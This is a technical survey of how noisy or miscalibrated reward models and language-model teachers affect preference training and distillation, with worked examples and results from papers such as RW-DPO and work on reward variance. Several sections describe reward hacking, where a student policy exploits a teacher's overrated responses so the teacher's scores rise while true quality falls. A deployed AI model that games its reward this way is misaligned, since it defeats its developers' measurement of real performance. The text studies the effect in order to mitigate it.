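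Squared error works badly when the teacher's scores contain rare, one-sided errors. If a fault in the scoring software adds 20 points to one score in ten, the average score is 2 points too high and the student learns that inflated average. A Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, reduces this effect. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this type to stop very large differences from dominating training, although its teacher is another language model and the student matches that model's token probabilities.

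### Mistakes that repeat

A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its fresh noise and loss floor are both zero, however wrong the scores are. If it scores one response $\delta$ points too high, every pass through the data repeats the error, and a student that fits the scores exactly multiplies that response's odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The next table shows what happens at $\beta=1$ when the teacher scores A and B correctly but scores C too high.

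| Teacher's error on C | A | B | C | Average true reward | Average teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| +1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| +2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| +3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 2.35 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 1.10, so an error of 2 removes nearly all the benefit of training and an error of 3 leaves the student worse than it started. With the error of 3, the teacher's average score rises from 1.70 under the reference policy to 2.35 after training even though the true reward falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

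Raising $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference and limits the damage, but it can't always turn a loss into a gain. When $\beta$ is large, the change in average true reward is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\text{true reward},\ \text{teacher's score}\big),$$

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. In the example it is 0.49 for a correct teacher, 0.05 when the teacher overrates C by 2, and −0.17 when it overrates C by 3. Once the covariance is negative, even the slightest training makes the policy worse. At $\beta=5$, the student of the teacher with the error of 3 still has an average true reward of 1.06, below the 1.10 it started with, and no value of $\beta$ brings it above 1.10.

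Overrating a bad response can do more damage than underrating a good one, because underrating can remove only that response's probability, while overrating can displace all the other responses. If the teacher underrated B without limit, B's probability would fall to 0 and the average true reward would fall to 0.87. If it overrated C without limit, C's probability would rise to 1 and the average true reward would fall to 0.

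Repeatable errors that average zero across responses don't cancel either, because training favors the overrated responses. Suppose a prompt has a great many equally likely and equally good responses, and the teacher's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. An exact fit raises the average error of the student's responses from 0 to $s^2/\beta$ and gives the policy a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference. With $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the teacher's average score rises by 2 points and the KL divergence is 2, but the responses are no better. True quality falls when the overrated responses tend to be worse, as C is.

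### How label noise reaches the teacher

A reward model learns from labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose 20% of all labels are reversed at random, regardless of the responses. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss fits the win rates in the corrupted labels. A response that truly wins 88% of comparisons wins 73% in the corrupted labels, so the teacher learns a reward gap of 0.99 instead of 2.

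| True gap | Gap learned with 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.32 |
| No upper limit | at most 1.39 |

The teacher's scores preserve the order of the responses but compress the gaps between them, most strongly where the gaps are largest. The student therefore moves less than it should, which a lower $\beta$ can partly offset. With limited data, the teacher also fits some of the randomness in the labels, which causes a repeatable error in its scores.

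Reversals that depend on the responses are worse because they can put the wrong response ahead. More labels from the same people only reinforce a bias they share, such as a preference for confident phrasing. The best-known bias of this kind is favoring long responses.

### A learned teacher in place of the judge

In the online runs described earlier, Sun and colleagues used the ground-truth judge as the teacher. They then repeated these runs under the more realistic assumption that a developer has the judge's preference labels but not the judge. They trained a new reward model on those labels, starting from the SFT model, and used it as the teacher. The original judge still scored the results.

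| Training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance, online, judge as teacher | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| KL distance, online, learned teacher | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared distance, online, judge as teacher | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Squared distance, online, learned teacher | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| DPO, offline, on the judge's labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |

Without further training, the SFT model would score 50%, so the learned teacher barely changed the 70B student's win rate. During training, the learned teacher's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, as in the example with C. The win rates may even overstate how well the method works, because Sun and colleagues again used the judge to choose checkpoints.

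The runs with the two teachers share the same students, prompts and losses, so the change of teacher is the obvious cause of the drop. With the poor teacher, the choice of distance made almost no difference. The judge labeled every pair by its own scores, without random reversals, so the labels were correct by definition and noise in them can't explain the failure. The learned teacher trained on these labels and still made repeatable errors.

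It is less clear why those errors were so large. The learned teachers were much smaller than the judge and trained for a single pass over the pairs. Their training responses all came from the SFT model, whereas the student's responses became less like that model's as it trained. Sun and colleagues don't report how accurate the learned teachers were, and they didn't try to find the best way to train one. The two sizes are also hard to compare because the 8B teacher was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the 70B teacher with a regression objective.

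The experiment also has no offline run with the learned teacher, so it can't show how much of the damage came from online sampling. Online training has a feedback loop that offline training lacks. If the teacher overrates a type of response, the student produces more of it, the teacher scores those responses highly too, and the type becomes still more common. Sun and colleagues suggest that a few rounds of offline training are less exposed to this loop, because the responses stay fixed within each round. They recommend repeated offline training with new labels in every round when people are the only reliable judges.

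DPO used the same labels without a teacher and beat the learned-teacher runs by 13 points at 8B and 29 points at 70B. This is the strongest result against training a reward model on a preference dataset and optimizing it online. It doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which an explicit reward model helped a second stage of DPO. Their reward model only picked the best and worst of eight responses, twice, so the student had much less opportunity to exploit its mistakes.

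### Random flips on mathematics problems

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, tested reward noise directly, with a regression that closely resembles distillation. Their method trains on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so the checker takes the place of the teacher. For each sampled answer, the main loss is

$$\frac12\left[\sum_t\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right)-(R-\bar R)\right]^2,$$

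where $R$ is the checker's verdict, $\bar R$ is the average verdict over eight answers to the same problem, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions for token $t$. Without the KL terms, the sum would be the implicit reward of the whole answer. A second term, similar to PPO's update, reinforces individual tokens according to their own log-ratios.

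In the noise test, Kang and colleagues reversed each verdict independently with a probability of 25%. If a correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one 0, their average rewards become 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap between them halves but keeps its sign. For a squared loss, this is roughly like doubling $\beta$ and adding fresh noise, which should slow learning more than it misdirects it.

The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the comparison method was the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The next table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

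| Rewards | GRPO | VIMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, full training | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| 25% reversed, 200 steps | 32.2% | 35.9% |

The untrained model scored 21.1%, so both methods learned a good deal from rewards that were wrong a quarter of the time. We can't isolate the effect of the noise from these results, because the runs with correct rewards were longer. VIMPO's lead is 2.1 points with correct rewards and 3.7 with noisy ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO's token-level update is less sensitive to a wrong reward because the reward doesn't enter the update directly. That may be right, but each figure comes from a single run, and VIMPO would also lead at 200 steps if it learned faster.

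The test covers only noise that is drawn anew for each score. A faulty checker in practice would probably repeat its mistakes, for example by rejecting every correct answer in an unexpected format. A student could learn to avoid that format, and more samples would not correct this. The results also provide little evidence about reward models for open-ended writing, where no program can supply a correct verdict.

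### Distillation with uncertain labels

Some labels carry little information because the two responses are about equally good. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, report that about 17% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset have tied scores. Their method, DRDO, trains on a reward model's scores and on preference labels at once, and it drops the reference policy. The loss on a pair is

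$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)\big)^2-\alpha\,(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $p_w=\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$ measures how strongly the policy already favors the labeled winner, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants.

The first term resembles the distillation loss, but its $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ come from an extra output layer on the student, much like the one that turns a language model into a reward model, rather than from the implicit reward. Matching every gap therefore doesn't require the student's token probabilities to take any particular value. In ordinary distillation, overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. In DRDO, the same error affects the student's text only through the layers that the extra output layer shares with the rest of the network, and no formula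 gives the size of the effect. This may protect the policy from the teacher's mistakes, but it also weakens the influence of correct scores.

The second term uses the labels to train the token probabilities directly. With $\gamma=2$, its weight $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ is 0.01 when $p_w$ is 0.9, 0.25 when $p_w$ is 0.5 and 0.81 when $p_w$ is 0.1. Nath and colleagues want the policy to keep learning from pairs it does not separate well. But $p_w$ can also be low because the policy is right and the label is wrong, and those pairs get the largest weights, so the term handles ties better than reversed labels.

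To test the method on uncertain preferences, Nath and colleagues split a set of paired Reddit summaries in two. One part had pairs of very different summaries where the labelers were confident in their choice, and the other had pairs of similar summaries where they were unsure. They used the method to train a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on each part and on the full set. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of news articles with those of models trained by DPO and by e-DPO, a version of Fisch and colleagues' distillation that uses several reward models.

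| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against DPO | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Clear preferences | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Uncertain preferences | 79.8% | 79.0% |

DRDO won by a wide margin everywhere, and its lead was about the same on both parts. The lead should have been larger on the uncertain pairs if DRDO's handling of uncertainty explained the result, so there is reason to doubt that explanation. The size of the lead is also hard to reconcile with a second comparison, in which human-written summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO, a range of less than six points. On the AlpacaEval prompts, DRDO beat each of the other two methods about 62% of the time.

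In a small test on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version with only the label term 85% to 15%, and a version with only the distillation term 90% to 10%. The second result is expected because the distillation term doesn't train the token probabilities directly. None of these experiments used deliberately reversed labels, so they don't measure how well DRDO works when labels are wrong.

### Weighting labels by reliability

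A label that contradicts what a model has learned from all the other labels is more likely than average to be wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, build a version of DPO on this idea, called RW-DPO. Each label $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for the label as recorded is

$$w_i\,\sigma(a_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-a_i),$$

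where $a_i$ is the student's implicit reward gap in favor of the labeled winner. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the label has no influence, because the probability is one half whatever the gap. At 0 the label counts in reverse.

Weights that could vary freely would explain away any label that didn't fit, so a penalty holds them at 1 unless the evidence is strong. The training procedure alternates between the weights and the policy:

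1. Train with ordinary DPO, so that the policy has learned the general pattern of the labels.
2. Divide every gap by a robust estimate of the gaps' standard deviation.
3. Keep $w_i=1$ for any label that the policy agrees with or contradicts only mildly, and lower the weight of the rest by a fixed formula.
4. Train the policy further with the new weights, then return to step 2.

With Luo and colleagues' language-model settings, weights start to fall once the policy contradicts a label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. After one pass, a contradiction of 1 standard deviation gives a weight of 0.91, and 2 standard deviations give 0.66. If the student's unscaled gap is also −2, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.66 cuts the pair's pull on that gap from 0.88 to 0.09. DPO and DRDO both update strongly on such a pair, because they treat the disagreement as something the policy still has to learn.

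Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and reversed a share of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a separate reward model. Two of the other methods, label-smoothed DPO and rDPO, adjust the loss for a known overall rate of reversal. PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the opposite label, depending on the student's gap.

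| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO lost about 15 points as the share of reversed labels rose to 30%, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO lost nothing. Finding the reversed labels can't fully explain this. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO's win rates were just as good, even though it did no better than chance at directing its corrections to the reversed labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed. A likely reason is that both reduce the influence of pairs that contradict the student, which may help whether or not the label is wrong. Giving RW-DPO's weights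 to randomly chosen pairs would help test this explanation.

Simulations with a linear reward help to separate the effects because the right answer is known. Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the true and estimated directions of preference, which is an error in what the model values. They also measured a relative error that includes mistakes of scale. The figures for random reversals, and for reversals that depended on a feature unrelated to true quality, are averages over reversal rates from 10% to 40%.

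| Reversed labels | Measure | DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Relative error | 0.632 | 0.381 | 0.162 |
| Random | Angle | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Feature-dependent | Relative error | 0.666 | 0.526 | 0.167 |
| Feature-dependent | Angle | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| Only on clear-cut pairs | Angle | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When labels are reversed at random, RW-DPO mostly undoes the compression of the gaps but hardly improves the direction. It restores most of the direction when the reversals are limited to clear-cut pairs (a true gap of at least 3.5). In that case, it flagged 95% of the reversed labels and under 1% of the correct ones.

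Close pairs are difficult for any method that has one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knew the true rewards would have a probability of $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$ of misjudging whether it had been reversed, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. This probability is 12% at a gap of 2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs takes gaps of around $\log n$, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs, and few real preferences are that strong.

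RW-DPO cannot correct a bias that most labelers share. The student learns the bias in step 1, and RW-DPO then lowers the weights of the labels that contradict it, which are the correct ones. The small improvement in angle for feature-dependent reversals is consistent with this. Luo and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the first fit already points in roughly the right direction, and they note that a minority of feature-dependent reversals can break that assumption. The guarantees also don't cover the settings they used for the language model.

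The weights require only a reward gap, so a developer could use them when training a reward model and then distill that model. This would correct some of the random errors that the teacher learns from the labels. The weights can't reveal that a finished teacher overrates C, because the teacher's scores don't contradict one another.

### A noise scale for each prompt

Some prompts produce noisier labels than others, for example because the request is vague. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt and use it to decide how sharply the loss reacts. Their data also record how strongly the labeler preferred the winner, and they turn this rating into a margin $m$. In the version that performed best, the loss on a pair is

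$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{a-m}{q(x)}\right).$$

The student's gap $a$ should exceed the margin, and a shortfall matters more when the scale $q$ is smaller. If the gap is 1 below the margin, the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to $a$ has magnitude 1.76 at $q=0.5$, 0.73 at $q=1$ and 0.31 at $q=2$.

Preference labels alone can't determine a prompt's scale, because doubling every reward for the prompt along with its noise leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Known margins can determine the scale if a prompt has several suitable comparisons, but most prompts in the data have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five auxiliary policies, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and measure each policy's gaps on its held-out prompts. They then train a small network to predict one scale per prompt from those gaps, the margins and features of the prompt. The network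 can only return values between 0.5 and 2.

They note that a prompt can get a large scale because its labels are noisy, but also because the task is hard or the auxiliary policies did badly on it. They prove that varying response lengths alone can produce different scales for two prompts that are otherwise alike, since a log-ratio adds up contributions from every token. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes this effect.

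With length normalization, the method's Llama 3.1 8B model beat DPO in 65.3% of comparisons on 800 prompts, as judged by a reward model. An otherwise identical model with every scale fixed at 1 beat DPO in 56.6%, and the model with learned scales won 57.7% of direct comparisons with it. Without length normalization, learning the scales raised the win rate against DPO by only about a point, from 54.8% to 55.8%. All the results come from one random seed, and the five auxiliary policies considerably increase the compute needed for training.

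The scale helps when noise varies from prompt to prompt, because it gives more weight to the less noisy prompts. It can't reverse a label, and since both responses in a pair share the same scale, it can't remove a bias toward one of them. In distillation from a teacher with fresh noise, the equivalent method would divide each squared error by the noise variance for its prompt. This would make better use of a limited number of scores, but it wouldn't change the best-fitting gaps, so the teacher's consistent errors would remain.

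## What makes a good teacher besides accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate teacher can train a policy far more slowly than an inaccurate one. The results concern reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, which sample responses from the policy and make those that score above average more likely. Only part of the argument applies to distillation by regression.

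### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A teacher's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses it scores. Benchmarks mostly contain responses from a mixture of models, but in online training, a teacher scores only the student's responses. Researchers call accuracy on the student's own responses on-policy accuracy, and accuracy on other models' responses off-policy accuracy.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. Each pair contained either UltraFeedback responses, which other models wrote, or responses from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the ground-truth labels for every pair. The teacher trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The teacher trained only on the policy's pairs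 ranked 63.0% and 66.0% correctly, respectively. The first teacher would score higher on a benchmark of other models' responses, but teachers like it worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

On-policy accuracy can also fall during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a two-dimensional toy problem. A small reward model was accurate on samples from the initial policy but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on samples that the new policy favors restored its accuracy near that policy. The policy came close to the optimum in three such iterations.

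### Reward variance

Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reward variance measures it, as the spread of a teacher's scores over the responses a policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the spread in scores across different responses, unlike the noise between repeated scorings of the same response. In the running example, two teachers could rank the three responses identically but give them scores with very different spreads.

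| Response | Reference probability | Wide teacher | Narrow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward variance | | 0.49 | 0.0049 |

Suppose the wide teacher's scores are the true rewards, and the policy has one parameter per response. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the parameter of each response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

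where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Under the narrow teacher every rate is a tenth as large, so the policy follows the same path ten times as slowly. With a KL penalty at $\beta=1$, the best policy for the narrow teacher has an average true reward of 1.15, compared with 1.53 for the wide one.

Multiplying the narrow teacher's scores by ten would make the two teachers' scores identical, so a fair comparison first puts teachers on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues did. Rescaling does not remove the problem, because the narrow teacher might also give −10 to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. Its scores would then cover a wider range than the other teacher's but still barely separate A, B and C.

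### Why low variance slows policy gradient

A language model turns its raw outputs into probabilities with a softmax, and the gradient of expected reward through a softmax shrinks as the reward variance does. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't quickly recover. Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

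$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the teacher's. Cutting the variance by a factor of 100, as in the table, raises the bound by a factor of 4.6. The actual slowdown in the table was a factor of 10.

Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate teacher makes progress arbitrarily slow, because it can give nearly equal scores to all the likely responses and still order them correctly. Another teacher makes progress fast because it scores one good response much higher than everything else. It ranks the other responses wrongly, so its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. At almost any level of accuracy, some teachers work well and others badly, so inaccuracy is not itself an advantage. How well a teacher works also depends on the training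 or selection method. If a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate teacher is always optimal.

The best teacher also depends on the policy, according to the third theorem. Suppose two responses are equally good. One teacher gives a high score only to the first, another gives a high score only to the second, and both give the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response and almost never the second learns quickly from the first teacher and hardly at all from the second. For a policy with the opposite tendency, the second teacher is better.

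These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second and third also assume one parameter per response.

### Experiments with seven teachers

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the Pythia policy with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. Besides the five learned teachers, they used ArmoRM and a modified copy of it that kept the same rankings but had smaller gaps between rewards.

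| Teacher | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

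The compressed teacher raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate teachers did. In the first two passes over the prompts, training with a learned teacher raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on that score directly. The next table gives the correlations with progress after one pass.

| Property of the teacher | Correlation with gain in teacher's score | Correlation with gain in true reward |
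|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy are partly due to the design, because two of the seven teachers are perfectly accurate by construction and also have the lowest variances. Among the five learned teachers, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so those five can't show which mattered. The compressed copy of ArmoRM is better evidence because it differs from the original only in its spread.

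High variance helps most in short runs. With more passes, the true reward under the learned teachers leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate teachers also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The goal of distillation is the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so this lower divergence probably matters more for distillation than speed does.

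In another experiment, Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The teacher that produced the highest true reward differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. One teacher had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised the score it assigned the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

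### Errors that speed up learning

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows that a wrong score can sometimes make policy gradient faster. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the mediocre response's parameter initially grows 26 times as fast as the best one's, so the policy can settle on the mediocre response for a very long time. A teacher that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this.

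The same mechanism matters for partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked better.

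An exact regression avoids this trap because its solution doesn't depend on the path training takes. But the wrong score can still raise the average true reward. At $\beta=0.1$, an exact fit to the correct scores gives the best response a probability of only 0.20 and the mediocre one 0.80, because the reference policy favors the mediocre one. Scoring the mediocre response −1 moves nearly all the probability to the best response. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 while keeping the correct scores has almost the same effect.

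Shang and colleagues also adjusted accuracy to ignore wrong rankings that are unlikely to do harm, which are those where every worse response scores below the policy's average. Policy gradient rarely makes such responses more likely. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, and no other known measure reliably predicts how well a reward model will teach.

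### What carries over to regression

At the start of distillation every implicit reward is zero, so the loss is the average squared gap between the teacher's scores for the two responses in a pair. If the two responses are sampled independently from the policy, this is exactly twice the reward variance, or 0.98 for the wide teacher and 0.0098 for the narrow one. The first update on fresh samples also has the same direction as a policy gradient update, so low reward variance makes the regression's early gradients small, as it does in policy gradient.

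If the teacher's rewards are uniformly compressed, a smaller $\beta$ fully corrects for it, so an exact fit to the narrow teacher at $\beta=0.1$ gives the same policy as one to the wide teacher at $\beta=1$. Rewards can similarly be multiplied in policy gradient, but when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the pattern of results didn't change. They suggest that when reward variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too. Regression on stored responses has a fixed target for every pair, and repeated passes can remove the remaining error.

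Training on stored responses also helps the policy learn from rare ones. Policy gradient learns almost nothing from a response that the policy samples once in a million times. If that response is in the training pairs, regression uses its full score gap each time the pair appears. The reference policy still limits how likely the response can become. Razin and colleagues also note that the natural policy gradient, which REBEL's regression approximates, would in theory overcome the flat objective.

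Restoring the spread also enlarges the teacher's errors. Suppose each teacher scores C 0.2 points too high. The average true reward of the wide teacher's student at $\beta=1$ falls only from 1.53 to 1.52. For the narrow teacher's student at $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 1.15, because the error is as large as the narrow teacher's gap between B and C. Variance alone is therefore a poor guide for regression, since the spread has to be large compared with the teacher's errors on the same responses.

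On-policy accuracy captures part of this comparison. In the example, the error doesn't change the wide teacher's ranking, but it makes the narrow teacher score C above A and equal to B. Once a developer has tuned $\beta$, accuracy on the student's likely responses should matter more for distillation than it did in the policy-gradient experiments. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Razin and colleagues list DPO and REBEL among the methods for which the question remains open.

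A single $\beta$ can't correct for differences in score spread between prompts. A prompt with ten times the spread of another adds 100 times as much to the initial squared loss. Value-based calibration evens this out, but it has the drawback described earlier for prompts whose scores barely differ.

### Language models as teachers

In on-policy distillation the teacher is another language model. The student writes a response, and each token gets the reward

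$$a_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. The reward is positive for tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does. Maximizing the expected sum minimizes the KL divergence from student to teacher. This is also the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$ and $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, for which the optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_T$.

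Unlike a reward model, which learns to compare finished responses, this kind of teacher learned to generate text. It scores each token without access to the tokens that follow, and its reward changes as the student's probabilities change. We can therefore infer little from its error rates about those of a scalar reward model. But both kinds of teacher have to score text that the student wrote, and in 2026 many researchers measured how well language models do this.

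### Strong teachers that fail

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was made by training the student further with reinforcement learning, and the student closed over 80% of the gap to it in mathematics. The other teacher had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher, but the student did not improve with it.

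The failing teacher's rewards were just as informative overall. A randomly chosen correct response got a higher average reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. This is a form of on-policy accuracy, so accuracy again failed to predict the outcome. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the larger teacher's token rewards conflict and partly cancel out. This can't happen within a response when the reward is a scalar, because the whole response gets a single score.

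*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a different failure. It compared four teachers for the same 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the strongest teacher produced the worst student, which scored near 2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. On average, this teacher gave incorrect responses a higher reward per token than correct ones. The teacher that produced the best student did the same at first, but its rewards came to favor correct responses as the student changed. A developer can also compare a scalar teacher's average rewards for correct and incorrect responses, wherever a checker can verify the answers.

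### Students that improve despite noisy signals

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) sampled one correct and one incorrect response from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student for each of 500 mathematics problems. They counted a signal as noisy if the tokens of a correct final answer got a negative reward or those of an incorrect one got a positive reward.

| Teacher's parameters | Noisy signals |
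|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% |
| 30 billion | 34.7% |
| 235 billion | 50.6% |

The largest teacher gave negative rewards to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of incorrect ones. Measuring noise by sign alone can exaggerate it. A teacher that gave every correct answer −1 and every incorrect one −5 would count as 50% noisy, even though it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one.

Neither removing the responses with noisy signals nor training only on them made much difference to the student's final accuracy. This may be partly because the filter was based only on the final answer, which is a small fraction of the tokens. Ding and Zhang also removed the teacher and gave a fixed reward of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, which raises more doubt about the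 teacher's role. A fixed reward of +0.2 made training collapse.

So some of the gains from on-policy distillation may come from making unlikely tokens rarer, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Distillation from score gaps can't benefit this way. If a scalar teacher gave every response the same score, all the target gaps would be zero and the policy would stay at the reference. The students' tolerance of noise in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a student would tolerate errors in a reward model.

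### Long responses and wrong answers

A language-model teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off long responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were correct more often than the student's, by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's text but by only 2 points after 16,000. Limiting responses to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens produced the best students. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, starting at the ends of the responses.

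*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the decline is steepest when the student has already gone wrong, so it trains on only the beginning of failed responses. A teacher that continues from a mistaken step may reinforce the mistake. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a capable student trained only on problems it had failed moved closer to its teacher's probabilities but became less accurate on new problems.

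*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the teacher ranked a student's wrong answer above a correct answer from the same student, using the total log-ratio of each response.

| Student | Teacher | Mathematics | Common sense | SuperGPQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 22.8% | 39.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 21.7% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
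| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 36.3% | 36.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 34.7% | 31.9% | 65.6% |

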